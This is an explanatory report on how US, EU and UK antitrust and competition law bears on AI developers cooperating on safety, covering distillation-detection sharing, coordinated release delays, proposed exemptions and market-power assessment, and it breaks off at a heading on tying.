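| **Business review letter or advisory opinion** | Usually months | The agency says whether it plans to act | None; triple damages remain |
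| **Notified research venture** | Notice within 90 days of signing | Rule of reason applies | Rule of reason applies; actual damages only |
| **Cybersecurity exemption** | Immediate, while in force | Exempts sharing about cyber threats | The same |
| **Defense Production Act agreement** | Months | A defence | A defence, including under state law |
| **Joint petitioning** | Immediate | Immunity for the lobbying | The same |
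| **Mandate or exemption from Congress** | Often years | Depends on the text | Depends on the text |

### Careful design

The quickest route is for the companies to cooperate without seeking permission, under an arrangement their lawyers have drafted so that a court would probably uphold it under the rule of reason. The arrangement identifies a specific safety problem, limits the exchange to information needed to address it, and leaves each company free to decide how to use what it learns.

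Good drafting makes the companies more likely to win a lawsuit, but it doesn't prevent one or reduce the damages if they lose. The risk of a lawsuit may already limit what they attempt. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models because they feared regulators.

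This route also works badly when companies need to act quickly. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw may want to call a counterpart at another company, but according to Just Security, the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to authorise such calls in advance. Start-ups can afford less legal review, so they have even more reason to stay silent.

### The Frontier Model Forum and model copying

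Careful companies have gone as far as exchanging safety and security information several times through the Frontier Model Forum. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither is any start-up.

The Forum's hardest recent problem is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each described large Chinese campaigns to copy their models this way. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six months. The evidence of a campaign is scattered across many companies. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says they could usefully pool account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts (scrambled versions that allow matching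 without revealing the text).

Bloomberg reported that three Forum members were sharing information to detect copying, but Meserole described more limited cooperation. He said members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it, because of antitrust concerns. Both accounts can be true if the members shared information only to detect copying.

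AI companies that share a list of suspicious accounts take on more legal risk if they all promise to block every account on it, rather than each deciding for itself. They would be agreeing not to deal with certain customers, which antitrust lawyers call a group boycott. A legitimate start-up listed by mistake would lose several leading suppliers at once and have good reason to sue. The companies could also slow the copying of their models by offering new ones only to trusted partners at first, but they would have to agree to do so, because one company's general release would defeat the plan. A court could treat that agreement as an output restriction.

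Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries, as well as antitrust law, may limit cooperation. A company that would rather not help a rival can use its lawyers' antitrust advice as an excuse.

### The missing guidelines

Until recently, lawyers designing such an arrangement could consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. The guidelines described two "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would ordinarily not challenge. One covered most collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. The other covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. A project including nearly every leading AI developer would have fallen outside both zones, but a smaller one might have qualified for the second.

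The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without offering a replacement. They said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal.

From 23 February to 24 April 2026, the agencies took public comments on whether to issue new guidance on collaboration among competitors (Abbott 2026, *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, cover page). RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and several others asked specifically for guidance on AI security. The agencies were still working on an update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), in which several former enforcers asked for the safety zones back. One said it helps to have bright lines to cite when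 advising clients. Experts were still calling for guidance in November.

New guidelines would show companies how the two agencies intend to interpret the law, but they would not bind a judge, a state attorney general or a subscriber who sues for damages.

### Standards bodies

Developers can take a safety test to a standards body instead of agreeing on one among themselves. The body invites anyone with an interest to take part, balances the groups on its committees, hears objections and appeals, and publishes a voluntary standard. These procedures address the Supreme Court's concern in *Allied Tube* about companies packing a meeting with supporters. They are also slow, so a standard that takes two years to write may describe obsolete models.

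Since 2004, a federal statute has required courts to judge standards bodies that follow such procedures under the rule of reason. A body that notifies the government is also liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. That limit does not cover the companies on its committees, whom plaintiffs would most want to sue. A closed industry group such as the Frontier Model Forum would probably not qualify, because the statute's definition of a standards body requires openness and a balance of interests.

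In the 90-day review example, a standards body could define what a proper review includes and how long it usually takes. Each developer would still have to decide separately whether to wait, because a mutual promise to follow the standard would recreate the agreement they were worried about.

### Letters from the agencies

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about a particular plan. They describe the plan in writing and supply the relevant documents, and the department replies that it does or does not intend to challenge the plan, or declines to say. The department reviews only proposed conduct, so companies must ask before they start. It publishes both the request and its reply, although companies can ask it to keep sensitive business information confidential.

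The FTC offers advisory opinions on similar terms. An opinion from the commissioners carries more weight than one from their staff, but the commissioners can withdraw either. The agency ordinarily refuses to advise on conduct it is already investigating, so its inquiry into the safety practices of Anthropic and OpenAI could be an obstacle, depending on the inquiry's scope.

Either answer often takes months, but the agencies can move faster. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, they aimed to answer urgent public health requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. In a 2014 precedent close to AI security, the Justice Department told CyberPoint, an American security company, that it did not intend to challenge a platform on which businesses would share reports of cyberattacks.

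A favourable letter makes a federal case very unlikely as long as the companies have told the whole truth and follow the plan they described. States and private parties can still sue, and triple damages remain available. In the 90-day example, the three developers might well receive an unfavourable answer or none. The government, and anyone who reads the published file, would then know that they had considered a joint delay.

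In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he was open to "creative solutions" but also had to crack down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He declined to comment on the arrangement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A request to share technical signs of copying would have been a good way to test how open he was.

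### Notifying a research venture

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, whose first version dates from 1984, encourages competitors to do research together and has no expiry date. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, so they cannot condemn it as illegal per se. The Act defines "joint venture" broadly to include testing prototypes and exchanging research information, so a shared programme of safety tests could qualify.

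To limit the damages they could owe, the members must also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The notification must list the participants and describe the venture's aims. The government then publishes a short notice, but no approval is needed. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has filed such notifications.

A plaintiff who wins against a notified venture recovers actual damages, interest and legal costs, rather than three times the loss. If the venture had cost customers $60 million, its members would owe roughly that amount instead of $180 million. The limit also applies under state antitrust laws, but it covers only conduct within the scope of the notification, so a vague or outdated notice can leave members liable for triple damages.

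Developers could use this route to build a common set of biosecurity tests, but not to agree on a pause, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, as Felstead notes. It also generally excludes terms that limit what members may research outside the venture. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the Act to allow temporary restrictions, subject to review, that respond to specific dangers such as a newly discovered capability. The Act is also designed for ventures formed by written agreement, which two researchers comparing notes on an urgent flaw will not have.

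### The cybersecurity exemption

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection to a narrower kind of conduct. Private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange signs of a cyber threat, or help one another prevent or investigate it, for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption protects them against claims by agencies and private plaintiffs, and it also covers state antitrust laws that are consistent with the federal ones. Companies do not have to file anything, but before sharing they must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. The exemption does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges about future competitive plans.

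The Act would cover a warning that hackers were trying to steal model weights. A warning about a chatbot's dangerous answer is harder to include, because the Act protects information systems rather than people whom a model's output might harm. It is also doubtful that the Act covers all distillation. Some campaigns use fake accounts and disguised network addresses, but others may do little more than break the terms of service, and the Act excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms. Felstead sees some merit in applying the Act to AI safety research but would prefer an explicit rule. Just Security considers the current AI risks to be outside the Act.

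The Act may also have lapsed. In February 2026 Congress renewed it only until the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Roll Call reports that a draft House bill would extend it through fiscal 2035, but that political objections have helped to delay a long-term renewal. The exemption still protects information shared by 30 September, but companies need to confirm that the Act has been extended before they rely on it for anything shared later.

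### Voluntary agreements for national defence

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government organise an agreement between competitors and protect them when they carry it out. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, but section 708 is permanent.

The President or a delegated official must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness. Officials then consult the industry and run the meetings at which the companies develop the agreement. The sponsoring official must certify that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, must find that a less anticompetitive agreement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. The government publishes the agreement, which lasts up to five years unless officials renew it.

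Participants gain a defence to civil and criminal antitrust claims, including claims under similar state laws. They must prove that they acted within the agreement, and they lose the defence if they acted in order to violate antitrust law. This route could protect the three developers' 90-day delay better than any other existing route, because the government would have approved the delay itself and would monitor them as they carried it out.

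Companies also cannot take this route without the President's support. The government has used section 708 mainly to secure supplies. One long-standing agreement covers shipping capacity for military emergencies. In August 2020, about five months after the President declared the Covid-19 emergency, the Federal Emergency Management Agency put another into effect for medical equipment. An agreement to reduce or delay supply would be unusual. The argument for it would be strongest if the delay gave the government time to check whether a model could help people attack power stations or develop biological weapons, because the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure.

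### Lobbying together

The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, lets competitors lobby together. In the first case, railways ran a publicity campaign against the trucking industry and helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads. The Court held that the campaign did not violate the Sherman Act, even if the railways wanted to destroy their competitors.

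The three developers could therefore draft a 90-day rule together and campaign for it, but they could not start the delay while they waited for Congress to act. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants and had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The city raised them, but the Court held that the doctrine did not protect the boycott. A joint pause meant to push Congress into regulating AI would have the same weakness.

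The protection also excludes sham petitions, in which companies use a government process merely to obstruct a rival. It does not cover unrelated talk at a lobbying meeting either, so if the developers compare launch dates after they finish drafting the bill, a plaintiff can use that conversation against them.

### A mandate or an exemption

If Congress required every developer to give the government 90 days with each new model, the companies would not need an agreement. Each would obey the law separately, and no developer could gain an advantage by opting out. An antitrust exemption would remove a legal obstacle to cooperation but leave each company to decide whether to cooperate.

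The main proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. A companion bill is before the House. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage. The bill does cover theft and distillation by hostile states, but also help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, serious damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control over AI, dangerous self-improvement and unauthorised access.

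The bill would exempt exchanges of information and assistance about these risks, as well as agreements to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI. For a delay, companies would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not have to wait for approval. The notice would be confidential, so customers might never learn that the companies had agreed to withhold a product.

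The exemption would be an affirmative defence, so the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce a covered risk, with at most an insubstantial part of their conduct serving another purpose. A plaintiff could reply that a delay also saved money on computing or protected sales of an existing model. Subscribers could therefore still sue, and the companies might have to hand over documents and prepare for trial before a judge accepted the defence. The Attorney General could also seek an order against a delay that was likely to increase the covered risks overall, even if the companies had acted sincerely.

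The bill states that it does not permit price-fixing, market division or boycotts, but that statement covers only information-sharing, not coordinated delays. The main protection against abuse of delays is the requirement that their only purpose be safety. Congress could close this gap by extending the statement to delays. It could also set a maximum length for them and require companies to publish at least a summary of each notice.

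Senators also tried to attach an antitrust exemption to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. According to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, they had secured a narrow clause earlier in the year, but it appears to have been dropped during negotiations. By the time Gold reported this on 17 September, Amodei had called for a slowdown and the exemption had become part of a much larger argument.

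### The argument over an exemption

On 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay, FTC chair Ferguson said that everyone "should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, because the regulations would keep out challengers and the exemption would let the incumbents coordinate. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson called this a personal opinion, did not name Anthropic and said that President Trump would set AI policy.

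Law360 later reported that the administration had called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to protect their position from competitors. Hanley and Rao, who consider the request a ruse, set out a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides what they call "real leadership". The administration has not opposed all cooperation, since in April it had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. Officials seem much more comfortable with American companies protecting their lead over China than with the same companies agreeing to slow down.

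The moat argument is stronger against some proposals than others. An exemption for sharing software flaws would hardly keep anyone out of the market, provided that smaller developers could also receive the warnings. A voluntary delay would not bind an outsider, who could use the time to catch up. But if the leading companies could also set the terms on which others obtained computing power or customers, they could use the same agreement to keep competitors out. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow could also keep competitors out, and companies can seek such rules without any exemption.

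The bill's supporters have their best case where one company cannot solve the problem alone. An article in Just Security argues that agency guidance would help but would not stop private parties or states from suing, and it cites cybersecurity as an example. In April 2014 the antitrust agencies declared that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cyber threats, but companies remained unsure, and Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. Its writers had developed a similar proposal for AI through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill. Their interest doesn't weaken the legal point, since an agency cannot waive another person's right to sue.

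The same history also suggests starting with information sharing, the easier part. The 2015 Act protected exchanges of technical information but did not authorise competitors to withhold products. Congress could give AI developers similar protection for sharing warnings and signs of copying, and leave coordinated delays to a process in which the government approves each one.

Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) consulted for *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* would go less far. The Chamber, a business lobby, published their anonymous answers in November without saying how many experts responded, so the answers are a collection of expert opinions and not a survey of the profession. Nearly all opposed a special exemption, and many wanted guidance or prompt business review letters. Guidance would not have prevented a private suit such as *Buist*.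 One expert recalled that industries had often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another warned that *Professional Engineers* might prevent agencies from weighing safety against harm to competition. One preferred direct regulation because the developers had shown that they lacked the incentive to protect the public.

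## Testing the same agreement under EU and UK competition law

Suppose three developers with European customers agree on a shared test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If a model fails, its developer must delay the release until it passes. In the EU, the agreement must comply with Article 101. Paragraph 1 bans agreements that restrict competition, and paragraph 3 exempts those whose benefits meet four conditions. An agreement that breaches the Article is void, so if one developer released a failed model early, the other two could not enforce its promise in court.

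The UK kept this structure after it left the EU. The Competition Act 1998 contains an equivalent ban, the Chapter I prohibition, with the same four conditions for exemption. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces it and can also fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

Article 101 also covers concerted practices, in which companies knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone operators, the Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough. The three developers have made an explicit promise, so they would gain little by disputing that there was an agreement or concerted practice.

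### Restriction by object or by effect

Some agreements, which EU lawyers call restrictions by object, are so harmful by nature that an authority does not have to prove their effects. They resemble agreements covered by the American per se rule, but a court first considers the agreement's content, aims and context, and the companies can still seek an exemption.

The developers start from a weak position, because Article 101 lists limits on production and on technical development among its examples of prohibited agreements. Their good intentions may not help much. Ireland's main beef processors agreed to cut the industry's capacity by about 25%, with those who stayed paying those who left. A study commissioned by the government and the industry had recommended a cut. In 2008 the Court of Justice held that the scheme restricted competition by object even if its only aim was to rescue an industry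 in crisis. The processors could argue the scheme's benefits only under Article 101(3).

The developers can answer that the beef processors removed sound capacity, while their own agreement delays only models that fail a test for a specific danger. The Court has also said that the category of restrictions by object must stay narrow. The developers' argument is reasonable if outside experts set the threshold and safe models pass easily. It is much weaker if the test measures general capability, because the agreement then delays models for being capable.

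If the agreement does not restrict competition by object, the authority must compare the market under the agreement with how it would have been without it. A developer whose own policy would have kept the failed model off the market can argue that the agreement changed nothing. But it would struggle to claim an exemption as well, because an agreement that changed nothing also produced no benefit.

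### The car emissions decision

The European Commission has already punished competitors for limiting technical progress, even though they had not fixed prices. On 8 July 2021, it fined BMW and the Volkswagen group (including Audi and Porsche) a total of about €875 million for colluding with Daimler over the cleaning of diesel exhaust.

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The carmakers were developing systems that inject a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to break these gases down. A car with a larger tank can use more AdBlue before the driver has to refill it. At regular technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges, and reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue an average car would use. Each then knew that the others would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology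 to do so was available.

| Company | Fine | Reason for the amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Volkswagen group** | About €502 million | Reduced for cooperating with the investigation |
| **BMW** | About €373 million | No reduction for cooperation |
| **Daimler** | None | It revealed the cartel and avoided about €727 million |

All the companies admitted their part and settled, so no court tested the Commission's reasoning. The Commission treated the collusion as a restriction by object. It took a further 20% off the fines because this was its first cartel decision based solely on technical development.

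Under the decision, the pace and quality of innovation count as competition in their own right, and a company that meets every legal requirement can still break Article 101 by agreeing with competitors not to exceed them. Both points apply directly to AI. The Commission also told the carmakers which of their joint work was acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the tank, quality standards for AdBlue and a shared software platform for dosing it. A common test for dangerous biological knowledge looks much more like the standard filler neck than like the carmakers' unlawful agreement on the tank itself.

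As with the American smog case, the comparison is weaker for the delay, because the developers would be holding back a dangerous product rather than a safeguard. That difference helps them justify their agreement, but the agreement still falls under paragraph 1 because delaying a model limits production. The difference also disappears if the developers treat the test as a ceiling and promise not to add stronger safeguards once they have all passed, which would repeat what the carmakers did.

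An agreement about advertising can cause the same problem. In April 2025 the Commission fined 15 carmakers and their trade association about €458 million over the recycling of old cars, in part because companies had agreed not to advertise how recyclable their cars were. The CMA fined carmakers and two trade bodies about £78 million over related conduct. The three developers should therefore leave one another free to build a safer model than the test requires and to tell customers about it.

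### The four conditions for exemption

An agreement between washing machine manufacturers is a better precedent for the developers. In the 1990s, manufacturers that together had more than 95% of European sales agreed to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient models. The Commission found in 1999 that the agreement restricted competition by object, but exempted it. It estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of buying an efficient machine.

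The developers would have to prove that their agreement meets all four conditions in paragraph 3:

1. **It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.** A lower risk of an epidemic could qualify, but the companies need concrete evidence of it. The energy use of a washing machine is easy to measure. The chance that a chatbot will help a terrorist succeed is not.
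2. **Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.** The benefit to customers must at least make up for the harm the restriction does to them.
3. **The restriction is indispensable.** The developers must show that they could not get the benefit with a milder arrangement, such as publishing each model's test results.
4. **Competition survives in a substantial part of the market.** The developers can still compete on price and on every model that passes. The Commission's guidelines on environmental and social agreements accept even an industry-wide restriction if companies go on competing vigorously in at least one important respect.

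In *Buist*, the executives' July 2026 statement about competitive pressure hurts the developers because it makes an agreement easier to infer. Under EU law, the same statement would help them show that an agreement was necessary, as the third condition requires. The guidelines recognise that a company may hold back from a costly improvement if its rivals could undercut it. The developers would still have to explain why the delay needs to last as long as it does.

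### Counting people who are not customers

The second condition is the hardest to meet for an agreement that protects the general public. In the washing machine case, the Commission was willing to count benefits to society even if individual buyers gained nothing. Its revised 2023 guidelines on horizontal agreements are stricter. Benefits to a wider group count only if that group substantially overlaps with the customers in the affected market, and only the customers' share is weighed against the agreement's harm. Drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel, for example, also breathe the cleaner air.

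A hypothetical calculation shows how much this rule matters. Suppose the delay costs the developers' European users €200 million in lost value but cuts by one in a thousand the chance of an epidemic that would cost the EU €1 trillion.

- The expected benefit is €1 trillion ÷ 1,000 = €1 billion.
- If users make up 25% of the population and would suffer in proportion, their share is €250 million, which covers their loss.
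- If they make up 15%, their share is €150 million, and the agreement fails.

The same delay therefore becomes easier to justify as more people use the product. The rule is less of an obstacle to delaying the largest chatbots than to delaying a specialist model that a few thousand laboratories use, even if the specialist model is more dangerous.

The UK has a more generous rule for agreements to combat climate change. In its 2023 guidance on environmental agreements, the CMA said it would count their benefits to all UK consumers, whether or not they buy the product. Its reasons were that the threat is large and affects everyone, which is also true of an engineered epidemic. If the CMA extended the rule to AI, the whole benefit in the example would count, with British figures in place of European ones. The developers would still need to defend their estimate of how much the delay cuts the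 risk. If it cut the risk by one in 100,000 instead, the total benefit would be only €10 million, and the agreement would fail even if all of it counted.

### Block exemptions, guidelines and letters

Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver. In the EU, companies could once notify an agreement to the Commission and ask for an individual exemption, but Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that the EU abolished these exemptions in 2004. Companies now have to assess their own agreements, with several kinds of help available.

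A block exemption is a regulation that automatically exempts a category of agreements. The current research and development block exemption, from 2023, covers joint research by competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25%. Three small developers could use it to build the test, but the leading three would probably exceed the limit. The exemption would not protect the delay in either case, because an agreement that limits output or sales generally loses it altogether.

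Under the 2023 guidelines, a standard normally raises no concern if anyone can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply and everyone can use it on fair terms. The shared test could meet these conditions, but the promise to delay a model that fails it does not, because that promise makes compliance compulsory.

The guidelines on sustainability are more useful because they let participants bind themselves. They even discuss agreements between competitors to phase out harmful products, such as some plastics. Participants must remain free to go further than the standard, and either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants' combined market share must be no more than 20%. Constantin describes this as the only soft safe harbour for standards between competitors, and it covers sustainability alone. The Commission defines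 sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure, so a developer could argue that preventing an epidemic also counts, though it would be unwise to rely on that argument without asking first.

The European Commission can answer novel questions in an informal guidance letter, as it did in 2025 for a port operator with a joint plan to buy electric equipment, but these letters do not bind national courts. The Commission also has a stronger power under Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003, which lets it formally decide, on its own initiative, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement if the EU's public interest requires this. This is close to a waiver, but companies have no right to apply for it, and the Commission did not use the power in the regulation's first twenty years. The Commission is now revising the regulation, which would be an opportunity to create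 a procedure for urgent safety agreements.

Under its guidance on environmental agreements, the UK's CMA invites companies to discuss their plans with it informally. It does not expect to fine companies that raised their agreement with it and acted on its advice in good faith. This would suit AI developers, who could change the length of a delay or the wording of a test before signing. British ministers, unlike the Commission, can also exclude an agreement from the Chapter I prohibition for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy, as they did when supermarkets needed to coordinate supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

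### Rules that serve a public aim

The developers might also argue that their agreement did not restrict competition in the legal sense, because it serves a public aim. This argument comes from *Wouters* (2002), in which the Dutch bar had forbidden lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The Court of Justice accepted that the ban limited the services available to clients but found no breach, because the bar could reasonably consider the ban necessary to keep lawyers independent. In 2006 the Court applied the same reasoning to anti-doping rules in swimming.

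This route would appeal to developers making a safety pact because they would not have to calculate anyone's share of the benefits. But *European Superleague Company* (2023), a case about rules that let football's governing bodies, FIFA and UEFA, block new club competitions, limited its use. The Court held that it is not available for restrictions by object, which can be exempted only if they meet the four conditions in paragraph 3. A month later the Court applied the same limit to minimum fees set by the Bulgarian bar, and in October 2024 it took a similar approach to FIFA's rules on player transfers.

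The developers can therefore rely on *Wouters* only if they have already persuaded the court that their delay is not a restriction by object. Even then their case would be weak, because the Dutch bar had a legal duty to regulate its profession and nobody has given the three AI companies similar authority over their industry. An independent standards body with published rules and an appeals process would have a stronger case. British courts have slightly more freedom here because *Superleague* was decided after Brexit, so they may take account of it but do not have to follow it.

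### Whether competition makes AI safer

European leaders have sent developers mixed signals. On 16 September 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told EU lawmakers that she would invite the main developers to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). The next day Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, argued at a conference in New York that competition itself reduces the danger from AI (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). A senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them.

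Ribera's wider concern is that a few companies will control the technology. In the extract the Commission published from her New York speech, she said that a priority had been to stop large technology companies from "leveraging their dominance of the past into AI". MLex (2026) reported that in June she had called for markets in which new entrants can challenge incumbents and "users retain meaningful choice". Customers who have a choice can leave a company whose model proves unsafe. Hua and Belfield similarly see responsible development as something AI companies compete on, and cite the reputational and commercial damage to companies that fall short, as in the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data.

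The opposing argument is that companies in a race neglect safety. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, each team can finish sooner by skimping on safety, and adding teams can make a disaster more likely. *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), from the American antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp's newsletter The Monopoly Problem, mentions a researcher who warned on leaving Anthropic that this race endangers humanity. Hovenkamp also doubts that enforcement after the event is enough. He argues that if it were, it would be hard to explain why so many organisations write safety standards for buildings and electrical goods in advance.

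Each side is right about a different danger. Competition protects people against a company that is too powerful or treats its customers badly. It does little about a model that could help to start an epidemic, because a release by one developer is enough. If each developer had an independent 2% chance of releasing such a model in a year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 6% with three developers and 18% with ten. Ribera's argument is therefore a good reason to refuse a general slowdown among the market leaders, but a weaker one to refuse a narrow test for biological weapons.

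An evaluator can protect competition by withholding each developer's detailed results from rival developers, a familiar antitrust precaution. This may also make the race less reckless, because in the 2016 model the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

### When the American and European answers differ

A developer has to comply with every competition law that applies to its agreement, and permission under one does not carry over to another. The Court of Justice settled this in *Wood Pulp* (1988). American pulp exporters had formed an association that a US statute exempted from American antitrust law, and they argued that the exemption should be respected in Europe. The Court found no conflict between US and European law, because the statute allowed the exporters to cooperate but did not require it. If Congress passed the Senate's proposed exemption for coordinated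 delays, the Commission could still fine the companies that used it. A favourable letter from the Commission would likewise be no defence against American subscribers seeking triple damages.

The answer might change if the United States ordered each developer to delay. The companies would then need no agreement, and EU law generally does not hold a company responsible for conduct that legislation compels. However, that principle developed around the laws of member states, so it might not cover an American order.

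Limiting the agreement to one territory rarely solves the problem. If the three developers delayed the release of a failed model only in the United States, they would reduce their legal risk in Europe, but someone could use the European version to do the harm the test was meant to prevent.

Dividing the agreement by activity is more practical. The developers can build the test and exchange warnings everywhere, under the strictest country's limits. They can put the promise to delay in a separate clause that takes effect only once they have an adequate legal basis in each major market, such as a statute in the United States, a ministerial order in the UK and a well-documented case under Article 101(3) in the EU. Until then, each developer decides for itself what to do with a model that fails the test. They should write the European case before they sign, including the evidence for the risk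 and the reasons for rejecting milder options, and should assume that an American plaintiff will eventually request it.

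## Assessing market power, partnerships and mergers in AI

A developer can also break competition law without any agreement with its rivals, by using its market power to shut them out or by buying them. An authority that suspects either one first defines the market, the set of products that compete with one another. It then measures each company's share, sets out a theory of harm (an explanation of how the conduct or deal would hurt customers), and chooses a remedy.

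The Justice Department is now working through these steps for Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), one question is whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", which it could then use against rivals.

### Defining the market

The standard way to test a proposed market is to imagine that one company owns every product in it and raises the price by about 5%. Suppose one company owned every paid chatbot and raised a $20 subscription to $21. If enough subscribers stayed to make the increase profitable, paid chatbots would be a market. If too many switched to a search engine, the authority would add search engines and repeat the test. Many people use chatbots for free, so the authority can instead ask whether they would leave if the answers got worse.

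An AI product depends on a chain of suppliers, and an authority may find a separate market at each stage.

| Stage | What customers buy | What they might switch to |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Processors for training and running models | Another maker's chips, or their own designs |
| **Cloud** | Rented computing capacity | Another cloud company, or their own data centre |
| **Models** | Online access to a model | A rival's model, or one they can download and run |
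| **Distribution** | A way to reach users or developers | Another app store, messaging app or model library |

How a court defines the market can decide a case. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the FTC's claim that Meta had a monopoly in apps for keeping up with friends and family. He found that Meta's apps also competed with TikTok and YouTube, which left Meta with too small a share to be a monopolist. The FTC has appealed. OpenAI could make a similar argument against Elon Musk's companies. Their lawsuit concerns markets for smartphones and generative AI chatbots, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). OpenAI's share would be smaller if search engines and office assistants also counted as competitors.

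### Measuring concentration

American agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. They square each company's percentage share and add the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of many tiny companies scores close to zero. Suppose five developers each have 20% of the market, and then two of them merge:

- Before the merger, the index is 5 × 20² = 2,000.
- After it, the index is 40² + 3 × 20² = 2,800.

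The agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. The agencies presume that a merger is unlawful if it leaves the index above that level and raises it by more than 100 points. This merger raises the index by 800 points and triggers both that presumption and a second one, which applies when the merged company has more than 30% of the market and the index rises by more than 100 points. The companies can try to rebut either presumption with evidence about how the market works.

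The increase equals twice the product of the merging firms' shares. In this market, a developer with 20% would therefore trigger the first presumption by buying a rival with 3%, since 2 × 20 × 3 = 120. The five developers' market was already highly concentrated before any merger, but that concentration alone is not illegal.

Market shares can mislead when the leader changes often. Suppose five developers take turns having the best model, and the leader wins 60% of new customers while the others win 10% each. In any one period, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares, is 60² + 4 × 10² = 4,000. Over five periods, each developer averages 20% and the index is 2,000. An authority could therefore find one dominant developer or five equal competitors in the same market, depending on how long it measured.

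In *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974), the government relied on past production to challenge a coal merger. The Supreme Court allowed the merger because one of the companies had already promised most of its remaining coal to existing customers, so its past sales overstated its ability to compete for new ones. An AI developer with millions of subscribers but no computing capacity for its next model would be in much the same position.

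A new leader on performance tests doesn't necessarily gain customers. A company that has connected a model to its payroll system may keep using it after a better one appears. Authorities therefore need evidence of whether customers actually switch, and of who has the chips, money and staff to build the next leading model. The index is a better guide for chips and cloud computing, where factories and data centres take years to build and market shares change more slowly.

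### Monopolisation and abuse of dominance

Monopolisation under section 2 of the Sherman Act requires both monopoly power and conduct that wrongly obtains or preserves it, so a company may lawfully win a monopoly with a better product. American courts rarely find monopoly power when a company's market share is below 50%, and often look for 70% or more. Under Article 102, the EU courts generally presume dominance at 50% and sometimes find it at around 40%. None of the five equal developers would qualify under either law. The merged company with 40% might count as dominant in the EU but would probably not be a monopolist in the United States.

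The live disputes over AI mostly involve companies that became powerful in an older market and are using that position to promote an assistant.

#### Tying

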